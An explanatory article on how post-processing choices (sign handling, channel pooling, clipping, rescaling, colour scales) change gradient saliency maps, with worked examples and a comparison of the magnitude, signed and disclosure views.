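# Post-processing choices that shape how gradient saliency maps look

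## How a gradient becomes a picture

A gradient saliency map is a picture, or for text a list, that marks the parts of an input to which a neural network's output is most sensitive. Researchers use these maps to find out what a trained classifier responds to, such as whether a network that labels photographs of skin lesions reacts to the lesion itself or to a hair lying across it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a bright pixel as one where a small change would alter the prediction most.

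The gradient calculation produces a large array of positive and negative numbers, several for every pixel or word, and a few of them are usually far larger than the rest. To turn that array into a picture, someone must decide what to do with the signs, how to merge the numbers that belong to one pixel, how to treat the extreme values and which colours to use. These decisions make up the post-processing of the map, and different choices can produce pictures that highlight different places from the same array.

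### The input gradient

An image classifier takes in the colour values of a picture and returns a class score, or logit, for each class it can recognise, such as "gazelle" or "soup bowl". A last step converts these scores into probabilities. The input gradient is the derivative of one class score with respect to every input value. It gives the rate at which the score changes as each value changes on its own. If the gradient at the red value of some pixel is 4, raising that value by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.04. With a gradient of −4, the score would fall by about the same amount.

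Why should this number count as importance? Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, argued from a simpler model. Suppose the score were linear, a weight times each input value plus a constant:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

If the network were linear, the size of each weight would show how much the corresponding input value matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the input gradient. Computing them takes a single backward pass, as in training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the derivative is carried all the way back to the input. Simonyan and colleagues used scores instead of probabilities, at least when they generated images typical of a class, since a class's probability can rise just because the scores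 of other classes fall.

The approximation holds only near the image in question. A feature can matter a great deal and still have a gradient close to zero, because the score has levelled off and no longer responds to small changes. This is called saturation. The gradient can also vary sharply between nearly identical images. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, shifted an image by amounts too small for a person to notice and found that the red, green and blue derivatives of a single pixel changed a great deal. Their remedy, also called SmoothGrad, averages the maps computed from noisy copies of the image; beyond 50 copies they saw little further change. Saturation and noise are both present in the raw map, meaning the signed gradients before any post-processing.

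A colour image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so its gradient also has three signed numbers per pixel. For a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient has 150,528 numbers across 50,176 pixels.

A text model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. The gradient for a token is a vector of the same length (*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, 2024). That length is 768 in the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and thousands in many larger models. A sentence of twenty tokens therefore has 15,360 signed gradient values in that version of BERT. These are harder to interpret than colour gradients, because a red value means something by itself, whereas a single coordinate of an embedding need not carry any specific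 information (*Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, 2021). A reader could look at the red, green and blue gradients of an image as three separate pictures, but 768 coordinates are too many to view this way, so in practice every text map depends on some rule for merging them.

### From signed numbers to colours

Most accounts start with the sign of the gradient. The person drawing the map can keep positive and negative values, only the positive ones, only the negative ones, or the absolute values. Captum, Meta's open-source library of explanation methods, offers all four options and defaults to the absolute value. Simonyan and colleagues also took absolute values. Smilkov and colleagues found that these gave clearer pictures for photographs, where the sign may depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. Some methods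 include the choice in their definition. Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from a late layer of the network instead of from the pixels, sets all negative values to zero. According to the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, the argument for this is that only the parts that contribute to the chosen class are of interest.

Pooling reduces the several numbers at one pixel or token to one. Three rules are common for colour images. The signed sum adds the gradients of the three channels, so positive and negative values can cancel. The sum of absolute values adds their sizes. The third rule takes the largest absolute value among the three channels. Simonyan and colleagues used this last rule, and Xplique, another open-source library, still uses it.

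The list for text is longer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* names the mean of the gradient's coordinates, the L1 norm (the sum of their absolute values), the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares) and the dot product of the gradient with the token's embedding. Recent work has not settled on one. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which looks for hidden triggers that attackers plant in language models, uses the L2 norm. *ABLE* (2026), which characterises language models by how they weigh the tokens of a question, uses the dot product, which can be negative, unlike the L2 norm.

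Clipping replaces every value above a chosen percentile with the value at that percentile. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that a few pixels have gradients far above the average, which can make the map almost entirely black if the values aren't capped. They found that capping at the 99th percentile was enough to prevent this. In a map of 50,176 pixels, this gives the top 500 or so the same value. Captum instead adds up the values from smallest to largest and sets the cap at the value where the running total reaches 98 per cent of the whole. If one pixel holds more than 2 per cent of the total, the cap equals the largest value in the map, so Captum clips nothing.

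Thresholding sets all values below a chosen cut-off to zero, which removes the faintest parts of the map. Cut-offs can also provide input for a program. To locate objects, Simonyan and colleagues used pixels above the 95th percentile of a map as samples of the object and pixels below the 30th as samples of the background, then outlined the object with a segmentation algorithm.

Rescaling then fits the map to a fixed range, usually 0 to 1 for an unsigned map and −1 to 1 for a signed one. The simplest method divides by the cap. A variant first subtracts the map's smallest value, so the least important pixel becomes 0. This does not suit signed maps because it shifts the zero point and makes small negative values positive. PAIR's *Saliency Library*, code from a Google research group, therefore keeps zero in place when it rescales signed maps. Each map has its own divisor, so equally bright pixels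 in two maps can have different gradients.

The last step is to apply a colour scale. Unsigned maps run from dark to light, or from white to one strong colour. Signed maps need a diverging scale, with one colour for positive values, another for negative values and a neutral colour at zero. Captum draws absolute values in shades of blue and signed values on a scale from red through white to green. The choice of scale affects the impression a map makes even when the numbers are the same. For example, a pixel with the value 0 is black on the usual grey scale and nearly white on Captum's blue one.

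### The standard recipe

One combination of these steps has spread from paper to paper. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, describe it in an appendix: take the absolute value of every number, add up the three colour channels, cap the result at the 99th percentile and scale it to the range 0 to 1. Write g(p, R), g(p, G) and g(p, B) for the gradients at pixel p. The recipe is then

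M(p) = |g(p, R)| + |g(p, G)| + |g(p, B)|

V(p) = min( M(p) / P99, 1 )

where P99 is the 99th percentile of M over all the pixels of the image and V(p) is the brightness at which pixel p appears.

Singla and colleagues took the procedure from the SmoothGrad work, linked to PAIR's code for it, and applied it to every method in their study to make the comparison fair. A year later, in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) followed the same steps for networks that diagnose skin lesions. They credited the cap to Smilkov and colleagues, who had in turn cited the paper that introduced integrated gradients. PAIR's library now provides the whole procedure as one function, with the percentile as a setting.

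In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value per pixel instead of the sum, mentioned no cap, and averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image. Later papers often credit them for the plain gradient map but draw it with the newer steps, as Singla and colleagues do. So when a figure is labeled "gradient" and cites the 2013 paper, readers cannot tell from that which pooling rule produced it.

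### Four pixels, worked through

Take four pixels with the following gradients for red, green and blue. The numbers are invented, but nothing about them is exotic.

| Pixel | Gradient (R, G, B) | Signed sum | Absolute value of the signed sum | Largest absolute value | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, −4, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| B | (2, 2, 2) | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| C | (0, 0, −5) | −5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
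| D | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the three rules ranks a different pixel first, although all use the same twelve numbers. The signed sum ranks B first, with 6. The largest absolute value ranks C first, with 5, and B third. The sum of absolute values ranks A first, with 8.

The last steps of the standard recipe start from the pooled values 8, 6, 5 and 1. With only four pixels, the cap has little effect. The usual interpolation between values puts the 99th percentile at 7.94, so A drops from 8 to 7.94. Dividing by 7.94 gives brightnesses of 1 for A, 0.76 for B, 0.63 for C and 0.13 for D. On a grey scale, A is white, B and C are grey, and D is nearly black.

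Summing the channels before taking the absolute value changes this picture. The 4 and −4 at pixel A cancel, and the pooled values become 0, 6, 5 and 1. Captum's drawing function uses this order. Its cap is 6, so the final values are 0 for A, 1 for B, 0.83 for C and 0.17 for D. A, the brightest pixel in the standard recipe, is now blank. On a signed map, dividing the signed sums by the largest magnitude gives 0, 1, −0.83 and 0.17. A diverging colour scale then shows B and C in strong opposite colours, D as a faint tint and A in the neutral colour. The zero at A means that brightening all three channels together would not change the score, but it does not mean that the network ignores the pixel.

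In Captum, the explanation method determines whether absolute values are taken before or after the channels are summed. The plain gradient method returns absolute values by default, so positive and negative values can't cancel when the drawing function sums the channels. Other methods return signed values, which the drawing function sums before taking absolute values. With default settings, a figure that compares a plain gradient map with a map from a signed method therefore also compares two ways of pooling, and readers can't tell this from the picture.

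### Other methods, and a test

The same steps apply to methods that refine the plain gradient. Gradient times input multiplies each input value by its gradient; in a linear model the product is exactly that value's contribution to the score. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a reference input, often a black image, to the real input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

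(x − x′) × ∫₀¹ ∇S(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the real input, x′ is the reference input, and α is the position on the path between them. The resulting values add up to the real input's score minus the reference input's score.

Looking at saliency maps is a poor way to judge them, so researchers also run removal tests, which delete the inputs that a map ranks highest and measure how far the class score falls. These tests depend on the order of the pixels, which sign handling and pooling can both change. With the four pixels above, a test that deletes one pixel would delete A after the standard recipe, B after the signed sum and C after the largest absolute value. Rescaling by a positive number doesn't change the order, and clipping at a high percentile only creates ties among the pixels above the cap.

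### Three views of the right choice

On the magnitude view, a saliency map should show how strongly the score reacts to each pixel and leave out the direction. The usual source for this view is Smilkov and colleagues, who limited the advice to data such as photographs and thought signs useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. On the signed view, the direction is part of the explanation because it separates what raises the score from what lowers it. This argument is most direct for methods like integrated gradients, whose values add up to a difference in scores only if they keep their signs.

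On the purpose view, there is no one right setting, and studies should instead disclose the settings they used. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a checklist for studies that use such methods, which includes whether the values were signed, absolute, normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, aggregated or recoloured before display. PAIR similarly advises users to choose the grey-scale function if the sign does not matter and the diverging one if it does.

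Proponents of these views disagree about whether a person can use the direction of a gradient at a single pixel or whether it is just clutter. They also disagree about cancellation. Someone who takes absolute values before pooling treats pixel A as the most important of the four, while someone who keeps the signs may accept its zero as the correct answer to a different question. Another disagreement is whether a single recipe makes a comparison of methods fair, as Singla and colleagues assumed, or favours the methods that happen to suit it. Proponents also differ on which map should be the default. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) observes that absolute and signed maps are both in common use and highlight notably different regions of the same image. Holders of the magnitude and signed views would each like their own kind of map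 to become the norm, whereas holders of the purpose view object to publishing either without saying which it is.

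## The view that a map should show only magnitude

Supporters of the magnitude view note that a gradient measures sensitivity. Its sign shows only whether a brighter or a darker pixel would raise the score, which someone who wants to know which pixels a network reacts to doesn't need. According to *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), the absolute gradient identifies the pixels that need the smallest change to shift the output the most.

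A short calculation used by Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, supports this. Nudge one input value by a small random amount ε that averages zero and has variance σ². If the gradient there is g, the score changes by about gε, and the variance of that change is

Var(gε) = g²σ²

Squaring the gradient g or taking its absolute value removes its sign. Both put pixels in the same order, so a result about one ranking also holds for the other.

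### The ball argument

This shows that a reader can ignore the sign, but not that ignoring it is better. Smilkov and colleagues supported the stronger claim with the example of a network that recognises balls, which should recognise both a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one. The gradient is negative on the dark ball, because darkening the ball would make it stand out more and raise the score, and positive on the white ball. Both balls are equally good evidence for the class "ball", yet a signed map shows them in opposite colours.

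A toy score makes the mechanism visible. Let b be the brightness of the ball and k that of the background, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose the network responds only to contrast:

S = (b − k)²

The gradient at the ball is 2(b − k). It is −1.2 for a dark ball on a light background (b = 0.2, k = 0.8) and 1.2 when the two values are swapped, so its magnitude is 1.2 both times. The background's gradient is always the negative of the ball's, so its magnitude is also 1.2. A magnitude map therefore shows the dark and light balls the same way, but in this example it can't distinguish either ball from its background.

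Whether signs are useful depends on the data. Smilkov's group thought they were useful for MNIST, a collection of small images of digits that are always white, so a positive gradient always means that more white at that point would help the class. The group preferred absolute values for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which objects and backgrounds come in every shade. They found the absolute-value maps clearer, but they judged this by eye, looking for highlights that fell on the object and not on the background. They wrote that such maps could not be evaluated quantitatively without a ground truth. They gave no numerical comparison of absolute and signed maps, and they offered the ball example only as a possible explanation of what they had seen.

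The ball argument also applies only to the raw gradient. If removing the ball means replacing its brightness b with a reference brightness r, then to first order the ball contributes the gradient times (b − r) to the score. With a mid-grey reference of 0.5, the dark ball gets −1.2 × −0.3 = 0.36 and the white ball gets 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, so the signs agree. Methods that multiply by the difference from a reference, such as integrated gradients, can therefore give both balls the same sign, but this depends on the reference. With a black one, the dark ball gets −0.24 and the white ball 0.96. A completely black ball gets 0 and vanishes from the map, a side effect that Smilkov and colleagues pointed out.

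Measurements in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) show the same divide between raw gradients and methods that use a reference. Murphy and Shrestha ranked the pixels of 1,000 ImageNet photographs by absolute value and by positive values only. They scored each ranking by combining a removal test with an insertion test, which starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Higher scores are better. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, SmoothGrad scored 0.165 with absolute values and 0.020 with positive values only, and the plain gradient scored 0.021 and 0.004. Integrated gradients scored nearly the same either way on ResNet-50, with 0.080 for absolute values and 0.076 for positive values only. On a second network, a vision transformer, it did better with positive values only, scoring 0.209 against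 0.164.

Murphy and Shrestha also checked whether the signed values of a random set of pixels predict how the score changes when those pixels are removed. For the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the agreement was indistinguishable from zero. These findings are somewhat more credible because the method the paper promotes gets its largest gains from its signs. They are limited, though, because the experimenters summed the colour channels before taking absolute values, so opposite signs within a pixel could already cancel. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, likewise found that gradient-based methods do better with absolute values.

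### Guided AbsoluteGrad

Do absolute values help across many methods? Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, set out to show that they do. They first sorted earlier readings of negative gradients into three groups:

- **Negative gradients do not point to the class being explained.** Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, attributes them to neurons that are inactive for that class. The designers of Grad-CAM suspected that they belong to other classes.
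- **Their meaning depends on the data.** Smilkov's group held this view.
- **They mark the class too.** Some researchers suggested that negative gradients form around important features and complete the picture that positive ones give. Others reported support from satellite and aerial images.

Huang and Liu agreed with the last group. Their method makes 20 noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, but takes the absolute value of every gradient before averaging. A pixel with gradients of 3 and −3 in two copies averages to 0 in SmoothGrad and to 3 here. The method then multiplies each average by a "variance guide". In their preferred version, the guide is 1 for the 15 per cent of pixels whose gradients vary most between copies, and the variance itself for the rest.

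They also proposed a metric, ReCover And Predict (RCAP). It reveals the top 10 per cent of pixels on an empty image, then the top 20 per cent, and so on up to 50. At each stage it multiplies the probability that the network gives to the class by the share of the map's total value that lies in the revealed pixels. RCAP is the average of these products.

The ablation, which varied one ingredient at a time, covered SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, its variants guided IG and BlurIG, and guided backpropagation. For each method, Huang and Liu kept only the positive gradients, only the negative ones, or the absolute values, and divided the resulting score by the unaltered method's score. They then averaged these ratios over the five methods, so 1.00 means no change. They used 3,976 photographs from ImageNet-S (which includes object outlines), 3,000 skin lesion images from the ISIC collection and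 5,432 scenes from Places365.

| Images | Measure | Positive only | Negative only | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-S | Dice loss against outlines (lower is better) | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet-S | Mean absolute error against outlines (lower is better) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet-S | RCAP (higher is better) | 1.71 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| ImageNet-S | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
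| ImageNet-S | Insertion (higher is better) | 1.05 | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| ISIC | RCAP (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| ISIC | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| ISIC | Insertion (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Places365 | RCAP (higher is better) | 2.26 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Places365 | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| Places365 | Insertion (higher is better) | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.12 |

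Absolute values gave the best insertion scores on all three datasets, but led positive gradients by 0.02 or less on two of them. Positive gradients gave the best deletion scores on all three. On ImageNet-S and Places365, taking absolute values gave worse deletion scores than leaving the maps unchanged.

The RCAP results look the most impressive but are the hardest to trust. On ImageNet-S and Places365, RCAP rose whether the experimenters kept the positive or the negative values, so finding the informative sign can't explain the whole gain. RCAP is higher for maps that concentrate their total in a few pixels, and a map with many zeros is more concentrated regardless of which values the zeros replaced.

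The better evidence for the magnitude view is the column for negative gradients alone. Using just these gradients lowered the insertion score by only 2 per cent on each set. If negative gradients were noise, or belonged to other classes, a map made only from them should have been much worse at finding the relevant pixels.

With the variance guide switched off, the method is close to SmoothGrad with absolute values taken before averaging, which makes the comparison simpler. On ImageNet-S, this version improved insertion from 0.605 to 0.684 but worsened deletion from 0.078 to 0.108. The pattern was the same on Places365, while both measures improved on the skin lesions. The ablation leaves out the plain gradient, the map to which researchers most often apply absolute values, and it averages results over five methods, so it doesn't show how each one behaved. Huang and Liu were also promoting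 both a method and the metric on which it does best. On ImageNet-S, the full method scored 0.438 on RCAP against 0.107 for SmoothGrad, but SmoothGrad did better on deletion, an older metric.

### When the sign goes

In these methods, much depends on whether the sign goes before or after averaging. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how much. They replaced the highest-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. A good ranking removes what a network needs, so accuracy should collapse. On Food 101, a set of photographs of dishes, a network trained on intact images was right 84.5 per cent of the time. After the removal of 90 per cent of the pixels, accuracy was as follows:

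| Ranking | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|
| Random | 68.4% |
| Plain signed gradient | 78.4% |
| SmoothGrad, signed average | 83.1% |
| SmoothGrad, gradients squared before averaging | 8.3% |

A signed ranking can do worse than chance partly because it removes the most negative pixels last. If strong negative gradients mark important pixels, the 10 per cent of pixels that remain still hold much of the information the test was meant to remove.

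Squaring a single gradient, with no averaging, lifted the plain methods only slightly above the random ranking. Hooker and colleagues concluded that magnitude may tell more about importance than direction does, but that squaring alone could not account for the large gains. A standard identity suggests where some of the rest comes from:

mean of g² = (mean of g)² + variance of g

If a pixel's gradient alternates between 3 and −3 across the noisy copies, its mean is 0 but its mean square is 9. Squaring before averaging therefore also highlights pixels with unstable gradients, regardless of how large those gradients are at the real image. Sarpong and Commey raise a related objection to absolute values. The signed SmoothGrad average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, but the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

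*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) defends squaring the gradient on theoretical grounds. It shows that in integrated gradients the sign of a pixel's averaged gradient can depend on how far the method perturbs the input. If the sign flips as that distance grows, the value must be zero at some distance in between, and a pixel that matters drops out of the map there. Adding maps made at different distances can cancel real signal for the same reason. In the paper's deletion test on ImageNet, where lower is better, squaring improved SmoothGrad from 0.179 to 0.157 and integrated gradients (without the multiplication by the input) from 0.182 to 0.168. The paper ranks pixels in the signed maps by the negated gradient, so the test compares squaring with only one way of reading the sign.

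Myana and colleagues isolated the effect of the sign more cleanly in November 2026. Their method moves from a black image to the real one in small steps and divides each step's change in score among the pixels, giving more to those with larger squared gradients. They compared it with a variant that differs only in multiplying each pixel's weight by the sign of its gradient at that step. The unsigned version did better on insertion and deletion on all six networks tested. On ResNet101, its deletion score was 0.327, against 0.700 for the signed variant. The unsigned version was also far more stable when they perturbed the image slightly.

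The signed variant, however, matched the outlines of objects better on two of three measures. On ResNet101, its overlap with the outline was 0.25, against 0.16 for the unsigned variant. Myana and colleagues attribute this to cancellation in the background, where a pixel's gradient flips direction from step to step, whereas on an object it tends to keep its direction. They describe the unsigned result as a map of sensitivity and the signed one as a map of coherence. Their experiment drops only the sign of the gradient at each step. The finished map still has positive and negative values, because the score can rise or fall along the way, and they regard those signs as meaningful. The experiment is therefore little evidence for taking the absolute value of the finished map.

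### Clear pictures and narrow questions

This result also weakens the original case for absolute values on photographs. Smilkov's group preferred maps whose highlights fell on the object, but in the 2026 experiment the variant that fitted the objects better was worse at finding the pixels on which the score depended. A network may rely on the background or on scattered details, and a correct map would then look messy. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023) acknowledged in *A matter of attitude* that a noisier map could be more faithful to what the network has learned than their own sharper maps. Researchers also dispute whether absolute values can hide changes in the network itself.

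Supporters of the magnitude view can drop the appeal to clarity and claim only that a magnitude map shows where a small change would move the score most. The absolute gradient is correct to first order for this purpose, and the sign adds nothing. For example, a doctor who wants to know whether a skin-lesion classifier reacts to a hair has little use for knowing whether a lighter or a darker hair would raise the score.

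Readers often also want to know which parts of an image support the network's answer. If a network answers "spoon" for a photograph of a monkey holding a spoon, and the monkey lowers the score for "spoon", a magnitude map can still mark the monkey as brightly as the spoon. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* left absolute gradients out of its comparison because they cannot separate positive from negative evidence. The raw gradient's sign doesn't separate them either, since it gives the direction in which to change a pixel's brightness, and the monkey may contain pixels of both signs. Taking absolute values loses more when a method's signs do track support. For the signed method that Murphy and Shrestha proposed, ranking by absolute value instead of positive values lowered the combined score from 0.234 to 0.196 on ResNet-50 and from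 0.495 to 0.377 on the vision transformer.

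## The view that the sign should be kept

Supporters of keeping the sign point out that part of an image can count against an answer. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues left absolute gradients out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* for this reason. To check that such counter-evidence exists, they deleted pixels from a handwritten digit, starting with the lowest signed values, and the score for the digit went up.

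### Values that add up

The argument for keeping the sign is strongest for methods such as integrated gradients, whose values add up to the difference in score between the image and a reference, a property called completeness. Suppose one pixel gets +5, another gets −3 and the rest get 0. The score is 2 higher than at the reference, and the signed values add up to that difference. The absolute values add up to 8, which is not the difference in score between any two images in the calculation. A reader who takes the absolute map as a division of the score would give the second pixel three-eighths of the credit, although it lowered the score.

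A correct total does not guarantee correct signs at single pixels, since +1 and +1 also add up to 2. Ancona and colleagues therefore tested smaller sets of inputs. For each example, they drew 100 random sets at each size, from one input to about 80 per cent of all inputs, and replaced each set with zeros. They correlated the sum of the signed values in the set with the resulting change in the score. The correlation came close to 1 for at least some set sizes, which they took as evidence that signed methods can identify negative evidence correctly. On Inception V3, a larger network for classifying photographs, the gradient-based methods predicted the signs poorly and the maps were noisy. They also proved that none of the methods they compared can match the score change for sets of every size unless the network behaves linearly. Completeness is a good reason to keep signs in the calculation,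 but a weaker reason to trust the colour of any one pixel.

### What the sign of a raw gradient means

Raw gradients do not add up to a score difference, so taking their absolute values does not break such a sum. Their sign shows only whether increasing or decreasing a pixel's value would raise the score. It does not show whether the pixel's current value supports the class, as the example of the dark ball with its negative gradient showed.

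Ancona and colleagues explain the difference with an investment. Let the capital after ten years be

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

with 100,000 dollars in x₁ and 1,000 in x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar should go into x₂. Yet x₁ contributed 105,000 dollars to the final capital and x₂ only 10,000. They call the gradient a local attribution, because it describes small changes around the present input. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are global attributions, which describe what a feature contributes compared with a reference.

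However, multiplying by the input does not always settle the sign. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no input is negative, so gradient times input has the same sign as the raw gradient wherever it isn't zero. Many networks receive values centred on zero, often from −1 to 1. A dark pixel then has a negative value, and multiplying by it reverses the gradient's sign. The colours in a saliency map of the same image can therefore change with the input scaling.

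Researchers sometimes read the raw sign of a gradient as evidence for or against a class. Garret, Vacavant and Frindel (2025), in *Do Segmentation Models Understand Vascular Structure?*, computed signed gradients for networks that find blood vessels in three-dimensional scans. They read a positive value as an influence towards "vessel" and a negative one as an influence towards "background". Strictly, a positive value means that a brighter voxel (the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel) would push the output towards "vessel". The two readings roughly agree if vessels are reliably brighter than their surroundings, as digits are in MNIST, but they differ where a voxel's darkness is itself evidence.

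Do signs at least separate an object from its background? Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested this with 11 networks and three sets of images: chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, chest X-rays with collapsed lungs, and photographs of pets. Each set came with outlines of the relevant region. They converted all images to a single grey channel, so colour pooling played no part. Let a be the share of the map's positive total that lies inside the outline, and b the share of its negative total that lies inside. Their score is

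(a + 1 − b) / 2

The score is 1 if all positive values fall inside the outline and all negative values outside. It is 0.5 whenever a equals b, meaning the sign carries no information about whether a pixel belongs to the object. For the plain gradient, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP (a relative of integrated gradients that uses random reference inputs), the score was between 0.495 and 0.504 for every network and every set of images.

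This does not make the signs wrong. The background may contain evidence for a class, and an object may have features that count against its own class. But a reader of these maps could not have relied on one colour to mark the object and the other to mark its surroundings.

### Separate positive and negative maps

A single picture is not the only way to keep the sign. Llorente and colleagues draw two maps from one gradient:

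Positive map: M⁺(p) = max over channels of max(g, 0)

Negative map: M⁻(p) = max over channels of max(−g, 0)

Here g is the gradient of one colour channel at pixel p. Of the four pixels in the earlier example, A, with gradients (4, −4, 0), gets 4 in both maps. B gets 2 and D gets 1 in the positive map only, while C gets 5 in the negative map only. The larger of a pixel's two values is its largest absolute gradient, which is the value in Simonyan's original map, so the pair of maps contains all the information in that map as well as the direction.

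They added two stricter maps. An "active" map keeps a positive gradient only where the predicted class has a larger gradient than any other class, and an "inactive" map keeps a negative gradient only where the predicted class has the lowest. They reasoned that brightening a pixel can raise the correct class's score and still hurt the prediction if it raises another class's score by more.

They tested the maps on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The networks were a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 trained from scratch and, for Imagenette, pretrained versions of ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt. The removal test replaced the highest-ranked pixels with black or white, mostly in steps of 10 per cent, and recorded how often the network kept its original answer. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, which is lower when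 the answer changed after fewer pixels were replaced.

| Images | Network | Black: absolute map | Black: positive map | White: absolute map | White: negative map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small network | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Imagenette | Small network | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Imagenette | ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
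| Imagenette | ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Imagenette | ConvNeXt, pretrained | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The signed maps did better in all twelve comparisons, often by a wide margin. The active map never did better than the simpler positive map, and the inactive map did better than the negative map only on the ResNet-18 trained from scratch on Imagenette.

The design of the test explains much of the gap. Painting a pixel of brightness x and gradient g black changes the score by about −gx, so the score falls if g is positive and rises if g is negative. An absolute map includes both kinds of pixel, while the positive map includes only those whose deletion should lower the score. The results confirm that the sign predicts which way the score will move, which was not guaranteed on a complex network. They do not show that pixels with positive gradients matter more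 than pixels with negative ones. A fairer test would rank pixels by absolute value and then paint each one the colour that should lower the score, black for positive gradients and white for negative ones. Llorente and colleagues did not report such a test.

### Evidence from what is missing

A newer argument for keeping the sign concerns features that are absent from the image. A network may recognise an Irish setter partly because it detects no spaniel features. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) call this an encoded absence in *What is Missing?* and use negative values to find it.

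In their simplest experiment, Hesse and colleagues used a small network that sorted images by whether they contained a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" was high when green was missing and negative when it was present. Integrated gradients, applied to this output on an image without green, highlighted the red and blue pixels but did not show that green mattered. Hesse and colleagues then computed the map for the same output on an image with a green pixel. That pixel received a negative value, which showed that green counted against "no green pixel". An absolute map of that image would also have marked the green pixel, but a reader could have taken it as support for "no green pixel".

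Their second case uses the ISIC collection of skin lesion images, where colourful patches often appear beside benign lesions and a network can learn to use them as a shortcut. Hesse and colleagues built an exaggerated version in which every benign training image had a patch and no malignant one did. Training with a penalty on any importance that the map for "benign" gave to the patch raised average accuracy on images without patches from 51 to 77 per cent. But the penalised network classified only 17 per cent of malignant images correctly when patches were added to them. In the map for "malignant", computed on a benign image, the patch had negative values. The network had stopped treating a patch as a sign of a benign lesion but still treated a missing patch as a sign of a malignant one. Penalising this second map too raised accuracy on malignant images with patches to 43 per cent, and average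 accuracy on images without patches to 81 per cent, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data.

Negative values are noisy, and Hesse and colleagues warn that a negative value alone does not prove that a network encodes the absence of a feature. Myana and colleagues, whose preferred method drops the gradient's sign at every step, concede that explaining encoded absences requires the sign. Encoded absences also occur outside toy networks. In ResNet-50, pasting in the image patches that activated a channel least cut its average activation from 0.18 to 0.03, while random patches cut it only to 0.16.

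### Keeping only the positive values

Many maps keep the positive values and set the rest to zero, instead of taking magnitudes or keeping the signs. The usual reason is that negative values belong to other classes. Huang and Liu trace one version of this reasoning to XRAI, a method that scores whole regions, where regions unrelated to the prediction should have values near zero and regions that favour a competing class should have negative ones. On that reading the filter makes the map cleaner, but it also removes the counter-evidence that Hesse and colleagues found useful. It also changes the sum of the values, since +5 and −3 add up to 2 before filtering and 5 after.

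Discarding negative gradients causes more serious problems when it happens inside the method. *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) examined methods that add up only the positive gradients within a layer and methods that pass only positive gradients backwards between layers, as guided backpropagation does. The maps still showed visually striking parts of the image, but they hardly changed when the experimenters asked about a different class or replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. Such a map cannot explain a prediction, even if it outlines the object well.

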